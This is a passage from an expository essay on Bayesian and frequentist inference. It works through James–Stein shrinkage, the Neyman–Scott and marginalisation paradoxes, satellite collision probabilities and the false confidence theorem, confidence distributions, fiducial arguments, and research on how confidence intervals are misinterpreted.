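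To see why, write the estimate as xᵢ − c·xᵢ/S for some constant c. Its total squared error is

Σ(xᵢ − μᵢ)² − 2c · Σ(xᵢ − μᵢ)xᵢ/S + c²/S.

The first term averages m, which is the risk of the readings. For the second, integration by parts shows that, with normal errors of variance 1, the average of (xᵢ − μᵢ)·h equals the average slope of h in the direction of xᵢ. Here h is xᵢ/S, and the m slopes add up to (m − 2)/S. The risk is therefore

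m − [2c(m − 2) − c²] · E(1/S).

The bracket is positive for any c between 0 and 2(m − 2), and largest at c = m − 2. With one or two means, the bracket is never positive when c > 0, so this kind of shrinking doesn't help.

| True sum of squares, ψ | Expected total squared error of the 100 readings | Expected total squared error of James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 91 |
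| 10,000 | 100 | 99 |

The guarantee covers only the total error. Suppose one mean is 10 and the other 99 are 0. The expected squared error rises from 1 to about 25 for the large mean and falls from 1 to about 0.26 for each of the others. Someone who cares about the large mean, perhaps because it is the one drug in a hundred that works, has good reason to reject this trade-off.

The factor can be explained by a hierarchical prior, which treats the means as draws from a common distribution with unknown spread, for instance a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The readings then have variance 1 + τ². Since the average squared reading is 2, τ² is probably close to 1. If it were exactly 1, a Bayesian would halve each reading, which is almost what James and Stein do.

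*Finite sample inference for empirical Bayesian methods* (2023) describes a prior used by Efron that makes the match exact. It is flat in 1 + τ² over all positive values. Under this prior, the posterior mean of 1/(1 + τ²) is (m − 2)/S, so the posterior means of the μᵢ are the James–Stein estimates. The prior allows 1 + τ² to be below 1, which is impossible, but this hardly matters with 100 readings. So a flat prior can work well one level up, where all 100 readings bear on a single unknown.

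A hierarchical prior also corrects the estimate of ψ. Berger and colleagues recommend one proportional to 1/(1 + τ²). With S = 200, it gives ψ a posterior mean of about 101 and a standard deviation of about 25, which agrees well with the confidence interval.

Replacing τ² with its maximum-likelihood estimate is riskier when there are few means. Bayarri and Berger give an example with four means and S = 4, where the estimate of τ² is 0. Taken literally, this estimate would make the four means identical, although the likelihood falls only slowly as τ² increases. Even if τ² is 1, the estimate is 0 in 26% of samples. A flat prior on τ² avoids the problem, as long as the Bayesian uses the whole posterior and not just its peak.

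*Interval estimation for empirical Bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator* (Morris, 1977) reports that practitioners rarely used the James–Stein estimator, partly because it came without confidence intervals. Morris derived intervals from an uninformative prior. In his application, they were 37% shorter than the usual ones, yet contained the true values more often than their stated level.

### Two modes from one posterior

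In 1948 Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described a problem in which maximum likelihood gives the wrong answer however much data there is. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the error variance σ² of an instrument, and measures each of n objects twice. Each object has its own true value μᵢ. These values are nuisance parameters, meaning unknowns that the model needs but that nobody wants to estimate. Let x̄ᵢ be the average of the i-th pair and D the sum of the squared differences within pairs. The likelihood is proportional to

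σ^(−2n) · exp(−[Σ(x̄ᵢ − μᵢ)² + D/4]/σ²).

For n pairs of readings, the likelihood is highest when each μᵢ equals the pair's mean x̄ᵢ and σ² equals D/(4n), where D is the sum of the squared differences within pairs. The difference between two readings of the same object has variance 2σ², so D is close to 2nσ² and the estimate approaches σ²/2 as n grows. The estimate is too low because each fitted μᵢ lies exactly halfway between the two readings, which is usually closer to them than the true value is. With 1,000 pairs and a true variance of 1, the estimate is about 0.50 with a standard error of 0.02.

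With flat priors on σ and all the means, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, so its highest point is also at σ² = 0.50. This is the joint mode, the most probable combination of all 1,001 unknowns. A Bayesian who wants only σ would first integrate over the means. Each integral contributes a factor proportional to σ, which leaves

p(σ | x) ∝ σ^(−n) · exp(−D/(4σ²)).

This peaks at σ² = D/(2n), which is about 1, the correct value. The peak is the marginal mode, the most probable value of σ after averaging over all the other unknowns.

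Both modes come from the same posterior. The density is about 10⁸⁴ times as high at the joint mode as at σ² = 1 with the same means. But when σ² is 1, the plausible range for each of the 1,000 means is √2 times as wide, so the plausible combinations of means fill about 10¹⁵⁰ times as much volume. Most of the probability is therefore near σ² = 1.

Under a flat prior, the maximum likelihood estimate is the mode of the joint posterior, but it can differ from the estimate obtained by integrating out some of the unknowns. In 1912, Fisher preferred the joint mode to Bennett's method of integrating out the mean. With a single mean, this only changed the divisor in the variance estimate from n − 1 to n. When each pair of observations has its own mean but all share one variance, the joint mode's variance estimate approaches half the true value as the number of pairs grows.

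Integrating isn't always enough, because the result depends on the prior for σ. Bayarri and Berger show that the Jeffreys prior for this model is 1/σ^(n+1). It gives so much weight to small values of σ that it cancels the factor σⁿ from the integration, and the posterior again concentrates at half the true variance. The prior 1/σ works, and exactly reproduces the classical inferences for σ². *Fiducial, confidence and objective Bayesian posterior distributions for a multidimensional parameter* (2016) derives the same distribution by a fiducial argument.

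A frequentist can avoid the failure more easily by applying maximum likelihood only to the differences within pairs, which don't depend on the means. This gives D/(2n). So the failure comes from maximising over a thousand nuisance parameters, and both frequentists and Bayesians can avoid it.

*Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) tries to place such choices within one scheme. It gives each part of a prior its own confidence parameter, which controls how strongly that part shapes the posterior. The scheme's limits include profile likelihood, which replaces nuisance parameters with their best-fitting values, as in the joint mode, and empirical Bayes, which estimates part of the prior from the data.

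### Two Bayesians and one ratio

Integrating over even a single nuisance parameter with an improper prior can also produce a contradiction. Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described this in 1973 and called it the marginalisation paradox.

Suppose one component fails after 1 hour and another after 9 hours, and both failure times are exponential. Either the components have the same mean lifetime, or the second has ten times the mean of the first. The two hypotheses are equally probable beforehand. The failure rate η of the first component is unknown, and a Bayesian gives it a flat prior. Integrating over η gives

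same mean: ∫ η² · e^(−10η) dη = 2/10³ = 0.0020

ten times the mean: ∫ (η²/10) · e^(−1.9η) dη = 0.2/1.9³ = 0.0292.

The second hypothesis therefore has a probability of 94%. This depends only on the ratio of the two times, so failures after 1 day and 9 days would give the same probability.

A second Bayesian learns only that the ratio is 9. The density of a ratio z is 1/(1 + z)² under the first hypothesis and 10/(10 + z)² under the second, whatever η is, so this Bayesian needs no prior for η. At z = 9 the densities are 0.0100 and 0.0277, which makes the probability of the second hypothesis 73%. The first Bayesian got 94%, even though the two agree about the model and the prior probabilities of the hypotheses, and the first one's answer depends on the data only through the ratio.

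Other priors for η change the first Bayesian's answer. A prior flat in the mean lifetime, 1/η, gives 34%. A prior flat in log η gives 73%, and the contradiction disappears.

Jaynes argued that there was no real paradox, because the two Bayesians had different information. The first knew about η and held a definite prior for it, while the second ignored it. He thought the prior on which they agreed was the truly uninformative one. Dawid, Stone and Zidek didn't accept this, because the second Bayesian uses only a distribution for the ratio that the first also accepts. In 2007 Timothy Wallstrom attributed the paradox to applying Bayes' theorem formally with an improper prior, which need not give the limit of the answers from proper priors.

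A wide proper prior, flat between 0 and 1,000 failures per hour, shows what goes wrong. Failures after 1 and 9 hours still give 94%, but under that prior the first component has only a 0.1% chance of lasting an hour and would usually fail within half a minute. The first Bayesian's answers must average 73% over all the pairs of times with a ratio of 9. The 94% is therefore a good approximation only for data that the prior makes very unlikely, which supports Wallstrom's diagnosis. A prior flat in log η over a wide range doesn't make a lifetime of 1 hour especially surprising.

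### Satellites on a collision course

Satellite operators face a version of Stein's problem with only two dimensions. When two satellites are about to pass each other, tracking data give an estimate of their displacement at closest approach. In a simplified case, the displacement has two unknown coordinates, each estimated with a normal error of standard deviation σ. The standard calculation gives the displacement a normal distribution centred on the estimate. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) points out that this distribution is both a flat-prior posterior and a confidence distribution. A circle of radius 2.45σ around the estimate has a posterior probability of 95%, and also contains the true displacement in 95% of samples.

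But a collision depends on the distance. The satellites collide if they pass within R of each other, where R is their combined radius. The computed probability of a collision is highest when the estimate is a direct hit, and even then it is only

1 − exp(−R²/(2σ²)).

If σ is ten times R, the computed probability of a collision is at most 0.5%, so an analyst will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) stress this in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, and report that errors this large, relative to the size of the satellites, are the rule.

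Poor data can also make a collision look less likely, an effect engineers call probability dilution. If the estimated miss distance is 5R, the computed probability is about 1.5% when σ is 3.5R, 0.12% when σ is 20R and 0.002% when σ is 160R.

A low threshold helps only if σ is not too large. A NASA team treated any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would catch 91% of head-on collisions if σ is 10R and 65% if it is 20R. Once σ exceeds about 34R, it would catch none, because no possible estimate gives a probability above the threshold. For two satellites with a combined radius of 5 metres, that limit is about 170 metres.

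The false confidence theorem generalises the problem to any method that turns data into a probability distribution for θ with a bounded density. For any true value of θ, any level of belief below 100% and any frequency below 100%, there is a false statement about θ to which the method gives at least that much belief at least that often.

In the example of the 25 readings, the posterior density is never higher than 0.399, so the interval from 0.95 to 1.05 gets at most 0.1 × 0.399, or about 4%, of the posterior probability. If θ is really 1, every sample therefore leads to a posterior probability of at least 96% for the false statement that θ is outside this interval. Choosing a narrower interval around 1 makes this probability even higher.

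Balch and colleagues conclude that on this question "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong". The theorem alone can't support that conclusion. Someone who knew the true value chose the false statement in the proof, and it seems reasonable to doubt that θ lies in any particular narrow interval. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) grants that the result is trivial in one sense, but adds that false confidence also affects less extreme statements. The satellite example is more serious than the theorem because the physics determines the small region in advance.

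Papers disagree about whether the prior causes false confidence. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) attributes it to using the wrong prior, because posterior probabilities are reliable on average if the true values come from the prior used in the analysis. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) argues that the prior can't be the cause, since the false confidence theorem applies to every probability distribution. It also shows false confidence in an ordinary regression with 25 observations and a standard default prior.

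These positions are compatible, because one averages over many true values and the other fixes a single one. Suppose the true displacements of passing satellites are spread evenly over an area much wider than σ. Then the flat prior is right, and 0.5% of passes with σ = 10R and an estimated direct hit end in a collision. Worse data lower the probability for each pass but leave more passes that might be collisions, so the expected number of collisions stays the same. An operator who ignores every pass below a fixed threshold may then miss every collision. The probabilities are accurate in that case, but a low one does not mean that the data have shown the satellites to be safe.

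Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a confidence region around each satellite's position and changing course whenever the regions come close enough for a collision. Regions that extend four standard deviations limit the collision rate to about 0.23%, if the errors are normal and the tracking is unbiased. When the regions are large, operators have to make a great many manoeuvres or request better data.

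### A reply from confidence distributions

In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) traced the problem to the step from the two coordinates to the distance. They kept the frequentist approach but built a confidence distribution directly for the distance, using the sampling distribution of the estimated distance. The same method gave the interval 57 to 153 in Stein's example.

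In their illustration, R is 2, the true distance is 1.99, σ is 2.5 and the estimated distance is 5. The flat-prior 90% interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57 and just misses the true distance, while the interval from the confidence distribution runs from 0 to 8.63 and includes it. In repeated samples, the confidence distribution gives more than 95% confidence to "no collision" about 5% of the time. Under the flat prior, this happens in every sample once σ is above about 6.2.

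Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) replied in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that confidence distributions are reliable only for one-sided statements, such as "the distance is above 2". When the true distance was 2, the confidence distribution often gave high confidence to the false statement that the distance was below 1.5 or above 2.5. They accepted that operators care about a one-sided statement, so the proposed method can work for satellites. But in their view, a distribution that can be trusted only for some statements is not a distribution in any meaningful sense.

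Their alternative drops the rule that belief in a statement and belief in its opposite must add up to 1. If C(d) is the confidence that the distance is at most d, they define the plausibility of d as 1 − |2C(d) − 1|, which is 1 at the median and falls towards 0 in both tails. Belief in a statement is 1 minus the highest plausibility of any distance that makes it false. In the illustration, C(2) is 0.222, so the most plausible distance that would mean a collision has plausibility 0.444, and belief in "no collision" is 0.556.

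| Method | Belief in "no collision" | Belief in "collision" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior on the coordinates | 95% | 5% |
| Confidence distribution for the distance | 78% | 22% |
| Belief from plausibility | 56% | 0% |

The remaining 44% in the last row is assigned to neither statement. This avoids false confidence but makes decisions harder. An operator weighing the cost of fuel against the loss of a satellite needs a probability of collision, and "somewhere between 0% and 44%" may be too wide a range to decide on.

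### A prior for each question

Many objective Bayesians have responded by choosing a different prior for each question. José Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979. Roughly, a reference prior is the prior that the data are expected to change most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between prior and posterior as the amount of data grows. In standard models with one parameter, it is the Jeffreys prior. With several parameters, it usually depends on which one the analyst wants to estimate.

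For one of Stein's 100 means, the reference prior is flat. For their distance from the origin, r = √ψ, the reference prior's density over the means is proportional to 1/r⁹⁹. This exactly cancels the growth in volume, so the prior is flat in r. With S = 200, the resulting posterior puts ψ near 100. For Neyman and Scott's variance, the reference prior is 1/σ, the one that worked.

The same approach would only partly help with the satellites. A prior that is flat in the distance raises the highest possible collision probability at σ = 10R from 0.5% to 8%, but the probability still falls as the data get worse, as we would expect from the false confidence theorem.

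Berger and colleagues say that priors must depend on the question if they are to have good coverage and avoid marginalisation paradoxes. But such priors are hard to interpret as anyone's beliefs. The flat prior for the individual means implies that ψ is near 300, while the reference prior for ψ puts it near 100, so one person can't coherently believe both.

Berger and colleagues therefore looked for a single prior that would do reasonably well on every question. One of their examples has 1,000 categories and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. A flat prior on the 1,000 probabilities in effect adds one imaginary observation to each category. The two categories that contain all the data then get a combined probability of only 0.5%. The Jeffreys prior adds half an observation to each category and gives those two 0.8%. Both priors are proper, so infinite totals can't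 explain these low probabilities. Adding 1/1,000 of an observation to each category gives the two categories about 75%, which is much more sensible.

Berger, Bernardo and Sun did not find a general rule for choosing a prior. In *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015), they wrote that after many years they had admitted to themselves that "we were not going to find the general solution". They advise using the reference prior if it is the same for every parameter, and otherwise looking for a natural hierarchical model. If neither is available, they suggest a compromise, such as a prior whose answers are close on average to those of the separate reference priors.

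## Could confidence come first and the posterior be the approximation?

Objective Bayesians who choose a new prior for each question often judge it by the coverage of the resulting intervals. If coverage is the goal, they may not need a prior at all. Some statisticians prefer to get a distribution for θ directly from the sampling model. They think a Bayesian who uses a flat prior is calculating confidence, often only approximately, which reverses the claim that confidence intervals depend on a hidden prior.

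### Fisher's distribution without a prior

Fisher proposed the first method of this kind in 1930 and called it fiducial. In the example of the 25 readings, the estimate X is the true value plus an error U:

X = θ + U.

Whatever θ is, U has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Once the researcher observes X = 2, the equation becomes θ = 2 − U. If U still has the same distribution, θ has a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. This is the flat-prior posterior, but Fisher reached it without a prior.

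Critics reject the assumption that U has the same distribution after the data are seen. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), a survey, describes it as a decision to "continue to believe" in that distribution. Once X is known, anything the researcher knows about θ is also information about U. If θ can't be negative, for instance, an error above 2 is impossible. In the earlier example of laboratories whose true values cluster around 0, those with an estimate of 4 have an average error of 2.

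Bayes' theorem shows when the step is valid. With a prior p(θ), the density of U after observing the estimate x is proportional to φ(u) · p(x − u), where φ is the standard normal density. That density equals φ(u) for every x only if p is constant, so a Bayesian will say that Fisher assumed a flat prior after all. Fisher thought that someone with no prior information about θ had no reason to revise the distribution of U. They therefore disagree about whether knowing nothing about θ means having a flat prior or having no prior.

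The method broke down in models with several unknowns. In Stein's example, it gives the same misleading answer as the flat prior for the sum of the hundred squared means if applied to each reading, and a much better answer if applied to the sum of the squared readings. The two answers are different distributions for the same quantity, and Fisher never gave a general definition that would settle which was right. *Inferential Models* (2026) credits him with identifying a real scientific need, but concludes that his argument did not become "a general coherent probability calculus".

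### Stacking the limits

A confidence distribution uses Fisher's calculation without the claim that θ has a probability distribution. Singh, Xie and Strawderman (2007), in *Confidence distribution (CD)*, define it as a distribution, calculated from the data, whose quantiles are one-sided confidence limits. For example, its 95% point is the 95% upper limit for θ.

The machine that failed after 10 hours has an exponential failure time with unknown mean θ. The upper limit at level c is the θ for which a lifetime of more than 10 hours has probability c, so it solves e^(−10/θ) = c.

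| Confidence level | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for θ (hours) | 3.3 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 34.8 | 195 |

Plotting each confidence level against its limit gives the curve C(θ) = e^(−10/θ), which rises from 0 to 1 like any cumulative distribution. The slope of the curve, called the confidence density, peaks at 5 hours, while the likelihood peaks at 10. *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (Schweder and Hjort, 2002) uses the same model as its first example.

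The curve supports one-sided statements. The confidence that θ is at most 10 hours is e^(−1), or 37%, which is also the p-value for testing that hypothesis. The curve also supports intervals between two limits whose levels were fixed in advance, so 7.2 to 34.8 hours is a 50% confidence interval. For a range chosen beforehand, such as 5 to 20 hours, subtracting the confidence at the lower end from that at the upper end gives 47%, but this is not the coverage rate of any procedure.

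Schweder and Hjort don't always make confidence follow the rules of probability, even with a single parameter. They want the confidence that θ differs from a given value to be 1 minus the two-sided p-value. For an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1, this gives 95.4% confidence that θ is not exactly 0. Any continuous probability distribution for θ would give 100%.

A frequentist may find it odd to give a fixed number a distribution. *A Unified Scientific Basis for Inference* (2012) reports Xie and Singh's answer that a confidence distribution is a distribution for estimating the parameter, not a distribution of the parameter. On their account, a point estimate uses one point to estimate θ, an interval uses two, and a confidence distribution uses a whole curve. In *Comments on "Confidence distribution, the frequentist distribution estimator of a parameter"* (2012), the statistician Christian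 Robert calls these distributions "dual representations of frequentist confidence sets" and doubts that they add anything to frequentist theory. They seem useful and harmless as a way of reporting every interval at once, but whether they can replace a posterior is a harder question.

### Fraser's argument

Fraser thinks confidence should come first, with the posterior as an approximation to it. He took the phrase "quick and dirty" from John Tukey, who used it for rough methods of exploring data, and applied it to Bayesian posteriors. He tests any proposed distribution by taking one of its quantiles and counting how often θ lies on the stated side. Confidence limits have the stated coverage by construction. Flat-prior limits also have it in location models, but their coverage gets worse as the model or the quantity of interest becomes less linear.

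One of his examples resembles the satellite problem. The aim is to estimate how far a point is from the origin when its two coordinates are each measured with a normal error of standard deviation 1. Suppose the estimated distance is 5. A flat prior on the coordinates gives a 54% probability that the true distance is more than 5, but the confidence in the same statement is 46%.

The reason is that a circle curves inwards. If a normal cloud is centred on a point of a circle of radius 5 around the origin, 54% of the cloud lies outside the circle. A Bayesian reads the cloud as the posterior, centred on the estimate, so the probability that the true distance is more than 5 is 54%. A frequentist reads it as the estimates that a true position on the circle would produce. Only 46% of these are at a distance of 5 or less, and this is the confidence that the true distance is greater than 5. The curvature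 therefore raises the Bayesian's answer above 50% and lowers the frequentist's below it.

A 50% lower limit should be below the true distance half the time. The flat-prior limit falls short:

| True distance | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the flat-prior 50% lower limit | 0% | 28% | 42% | 46% |

The coverage is zero for a true distance of 1 because even an estimate at the origin gives a lower limit of 1.18. For larger distances, the shortfall is roughly 0.4 divided by the distance in standard errors, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as data accumulate. The confidence limit has 50% coverage at every distance.

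Fraser's most extreme example is a quantity that can't be negative. Every lower limit from a posterior on the positive numbers is above 0. If the true value is exactly 0, the limit is therefore always wrong, whatever its stated level and however much data there are.

Fraser's explanation is that Bayes' theorem turns two distributions into a third, and there is no guarantee about the result if one of the inputs was made up. In a *Rejoinder* (2011) to his critics, he imagines an oracle who knows the true value in each of a long series of studies. The oracle finds that confidence limits are right at the stated rate whatever the pattern of true values, while posterior limits are generally right at that rate only if the pattern matches the prior.

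This is correct, but the oracle could also sort the studies by their estimates. Confidence intervals may then contain the true value much less often than stated in some groups, as with the laboratories whose true values cluster around 0, whereas intervals from a posterior based on the true pattern would contain it at the stated rate in every group. Fraser does not object to a prior that describes a real source of θ values, but he regards using it as ordinary probability. His argument is strongest against priors that describe neither a real source nor anyone's opinion, and the flat prior is often one of these.

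### Replies to Fraser

*Statistical Science* published Fraser's paper with four replies. In one of them, *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, Robert (2011) answers that Bayesian intervals never promised coverage. He calls the match in location models "a coincidence on which one should not build sand castles", and he is happy that the posterior respects the bound on the quantity that can't be negative. This position is consistent, but a Bayesian who holds it can't defend the flat prior by pointing to the match. Robert describes the prior as a "reference measure" needed to make probability statements. If it represents neither frequencies nor beliefs, it is hard to say what the resulting 95% means.

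In *Frasian Inference*, Wasserman (2011) agrees with Fraser and adds cases where Bayesian coverage is even worse. Suppose we estimate an entire cumulative distribution from 100 observations. A band that extends 0.136 above and below the observed cumulative proportions contains the whole true curve at least 95% of the time, whatever the curve is. The usual Bayesian band, from a Dirichlet process prior, generally has a worst-case coverage of zero.

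Wasserman also shows how to use a prior without losing coverage when predicting a new observation. The researcher adds each possible value to the data in turn, ranks all the observations by their Bayesian predictive density, and keeps the value unless it ranks among the least plausible 5%. The resulting region has at least 95% coverage under any prior, even if the model is wrong, though a poor prior makes the region wider.

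Singh and Xie (2011), in a *Discussion* with the same title as Robert's, welcome Fraser's examples but object to his treating confidence and fiducial distributions as the same thing. They want to keep confidence distributions separate from fiducial inference, which they report people now call Fisher's "biggest blunder". Fraser replies that the methods are all "just pivot inversion" under different names.

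The reply most damaging to Fraser's programme is Zhang's (2011), in another *Discussion* of the paper. Zhang argues that regions with correct coverage can be needlessly large. In his example, θ is either 0 or 1. We can suppose that a reading has a standard deviation of 10 if θ is 0 and 0.1 if θ is 1. The central 95% confidence region then includes 0 for any reading between −19.6 and 19.6, and 1 for any reading between 0.80 and 1.20. A reading of 1 therefore leaves both values in the region, although its density is about 100 times as high under θ = 1 as under θ = 0.

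The construction goes wrong because it tests each value of θ without comparing it with the alternatives. Zhang fixes this by excluding 0 whenever the reading is between 0.80 and 1.20. If θ is 0, such readings occur only 1.6% of the time, and including 0 for some of the more extreme readings makes up the lost coverage. Both values still have 95% coverage, but when θ is 1, the average number of values in the region falls from 1.95 to 1. A Bayesian with equal prior probabilities would have compared the two values from the start.

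### Betting on confidence

David Bickel's *Coherent frequentism* treats confidence levels as betting probabilities. He compares them to a driver's belief about a speedometer. If 99.5% of new cars of some model have speedometers accurate to within 1 mph, most drivers will be very sure of their own, unless they notice a problem, such as a reading of 10 mph while parked. Bickel reasons the same way about a 95% interval. The levels of all the intervals together form a "frequentist posterior", and a decision maker can minimise expected loss under it without Bayes' theorem.

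When exact coverage is impossible, Bickel uses two distributions, one from limits that cover the true value at least as often as stated and one from limits that cover it at most as often. For a detector that has recorded 3 events, these give 73% and 88% confidence that the mean count is 5 or less. Someone following this approach could pay up to 73 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the mean is 5 or less, and would sell one for 88 pence or more.

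Any probability distribution is coherent for one set of data, so a single frequentist posterior satisfies the same axioms of coherence as a Bayesian one, as Bickel emphasises. But Bayesians also want beliefs before and after new data to fit together, and Lindley's theorem shows that confidence distributions usually fail this requirement. In *A frequentist framework of inductive reasoning*, Bickel suggests that being right at the reported rate matters more than coherence over time. He proves that, in a certain betting game, confidence distributions are the only ones that minimise the worst-case expected loss. This will persuade someone who cares about performance at every possible θ, but a Bayesian who thinks some values of θ are very unlikely has less reason to judge a method by its worst case.

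### Confidence as a kind of likelihood

Pawitan and Lee, who also defend "epistemic confidence", interpret the 95% differently, as an extended likelihood. Let T be 1 if the interval contains θ and 0 if it doesn't. T is random before the data arrive, with a 95% chance of being 1, and afterwards has a definite value that nobody can see. Lee and John Nelder extended likelihood to unobserved random quantities like this in 1996. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) explains that the extended likelihood of T = 1 is the confidence level.

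This theory includes a rule for learning from new data, which is to multiply the confidence density from the first data set by the likelihood from the second. Dividing a confidence density by the likelihood of the same data gives what Pawitan and Lee call the induced prior. For the failed machine this is

(10/θ²) · e^(−10/θ) ÷ [(1/θ) · e^(−10/θ)] = 10/θ,

which is proportional to 1/θ, the prior that matched the confidence intervals earlier. In models where no ordinary prior matches, the induced prior depends on the data, so the result can depend on which data set comes first.

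Michael Lavine and Jan Bjørnstad object that confidence can't be a likelihood because it depends on the plan for the experiment. For example, the 9 heads and 3 tails gave proportional likelihoods but different p-values under two stopping plans. *Statistical Inference for Random Unknowns via Modifications of Extended Likelihood* (2023) supports Pawitan and Lee's view and extends their result to intervals for random unknowns, such as future observations. The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different things. An ordinary likelihood compares values of θ, while the extended likelihood concerns whether an interval contains the true value, and the chance of that depends on the plan.

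### Where confidence and probability part ways

A data set can have many confidence distributions. For example, using only the first 9 of the 25 readings gives a valid one with a standard deviation of 1.67 instead of 1. Schweder and Hjort rule out such inefficient choices with a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful tests. If a single sufficient statistic summarises the data and larger values of it always favour larger values of θ, the confidence distribution based on it is the most concentrated around the truth, by any reasonable measure of spread. For more complicated models, they list robustness, ease of computation and even tradition as possible reasons for choosing one. The frequentist then has about as much freedom as a Bayesian choosing a default prior.

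Confidence distributions also don't transform like probabilities. Switching from θ to log θ causes no trouble, but taking the size of θ without its sign does. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of 1, and the question is whether θ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The confidence distribution for θ puts 34% there. Building one directly for the size of θ, from the size of the estimate, gives

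P(|X| ≥ 0.5 | θ = 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.159 = 66%.

Cunen and colleagues accept this consequence. They build a separate distribution for each quantity, as they did for the distance between satellites, and don't allow anyone to derive one from another. This preserves coverage, but the results can't all serve as betting rates. Someone who used two of these distributions to set betting rates could buy a £1 ticket for 66 pence and sell an identical one for 34 pence.

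Supporters of confidence distributions acknowledge their drawbacks. *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes*, an older review posted in 2026, says their main selling point is a posterior without a prior. It also calls coherence an important virtue of the Bayesian approach and says the machinery for confidence is "by far less developed".

Combining studies takes more information than their confidence distributions contain. Schweder and Hjort consider a confidence distribution that is uniform from 0.4 to 0.8 and give three models that could have produced it. The likelihood of θ = 0.6 is 1, 2 and 1.26 times the likelihood of θ = 0.5 in the three models, so a reader who has only the distribution can't tell how to update it. Schweder and Hjort therefore ask researchers to report the pivot as well, so that others can recover the likelihood, add the log likelihoods from independent studies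 and calculate a new confidence distribution.

Schweder and Hjort handle prior knowledge in the same way, treating earlier data as another likelihood and personal opinion as a penalty. In an example about bowhead whales off Alaska, a Bayesian team had three prior distributions but a model with only two free parameters, so it had to merge the priors by a kind of averaging. Schweder and Hjort instead turned each prior into a likelihood and added the logarithms. Their median for the stock in 1848 was about 13,000 whales, with a 95% interval from 10,900 to 16,100. The Bayesian median was 14,300, with an interval from 12,100 to 18,000.

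Adding has an advantage over averaging when the sources are independent, because several sources together should be more precise than one. But nobody had recorded where the whale priors came from, so Schweder and Hjort assumed a normal model "for simplicity", which means their method also needed an assumption that couldn't come from the data.

Sometimes the data don't support a complete confidence distribution. In a study of Norwegian monetary policy, economists wanted to estimate the ratio of two effects they assumed were not negative, and their 95% interval covered every possible value. Schweder and Hjort found that the confidence curve started at 0.025 and levelled off at 0.962, so no informative statement could have more than 93.7% confidence. They recommend reporting that limit instead of an interval that rules nothing out. A Bayesian with a proper prior could always report a 95% interval,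 though in a case like this it might depend heavily on the prior.

Recent work tries to restore some of the missing coherence. *A new look at fiducial inference* (2025) starts from the idea that θ would be known if the data set were complete. It simulates the missing observations, calculates θ from the completed data, and repeats the process to get a distribution. In a simple version for the 25 readings, a computer draws each new reading from a normal distribution centred on the average so far. The average eventually settles at a different value in each simulation, and these values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.99, almost the same as Fisher's fiducial distribution. The simulation needs no prior for θ, but it needs a rule for predicting the next reading, and a different rule can give a different distribution.

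## How are confidence intervals read in practice, and how wrong is that reading?

Most people who report confidence intervals are not statisticians, and few will have heard of betting tests or confidence distributions. In 2001 the American Psychological Association's publication manual called confidence intervals "in general, the best reporting strategy". Supporters of such advice argued that intervals are easier to understand than significance tests.

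### Six statements about one interval

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers in the Netherlands. The first-year students had not yet studied statistical inference. The questionnaire described a fictitious professor whose experiment gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. Respondents marked six statements as true or false, where "false" meant the statement did not follow logically from the professor's result. The table shows the share of each group that marked each statement as true, excluding two researchers whose answers were unusable.

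| Statement (paraphrased) | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The mean has at least a 95% probability of being above 0 | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| 2. The mean has less than a 5% probability of being 0 | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| 3. The hypothesis that the mean is 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| 4. The mean has a 95% probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58% | 50% | 59% |
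| 5. We can be 95% confident that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| 6. In 95% of repeated experiments, the mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |

Hoekstra and colleagues counted all six statements as false. The first four assign a probability to a parameter or a hypothesis, which frequentists don't allow. The fifth attaches the 95% to two particular numbers instead of the procedure, and the sixth implies that the true mean changes from one experiment to the next. On average, first-year students accepted 3.5 of the statements, master's students 3.2 and researchers 3.5. Only 3 of the 118 researchers rejected all six, and those who rated their own statistical experience highly did no better than the rest.

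Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, objected that some of the statements are true on a fair reading. They argued that "95% confident" can be shorthand for saying that a claim was drawn at random from a population of claims, 95% of which are accurate, and that we have no other basis for judging it. Respondents may have understood "probability" in the same way. Miller and Ulrich also pointed to textbooks by well-known statisticians that use wording close to the fifth statement.

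Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that no definition of a word can solve the reference-class problem. They made up the term "95% bunky" for an interval that comes from a procedure with 95% coverage. Suppose 10 people have an average score of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The usual t interval, from 0.1 to 0.4, is 95% bunky. If someone then learns that the true standard deviation is 0.15, the sample standard deviation is 1.4 times the true value. Among samples with that ratio, t intervals contain the true mean 99.8% of the time, so the same interval is also 99.8% bunky.

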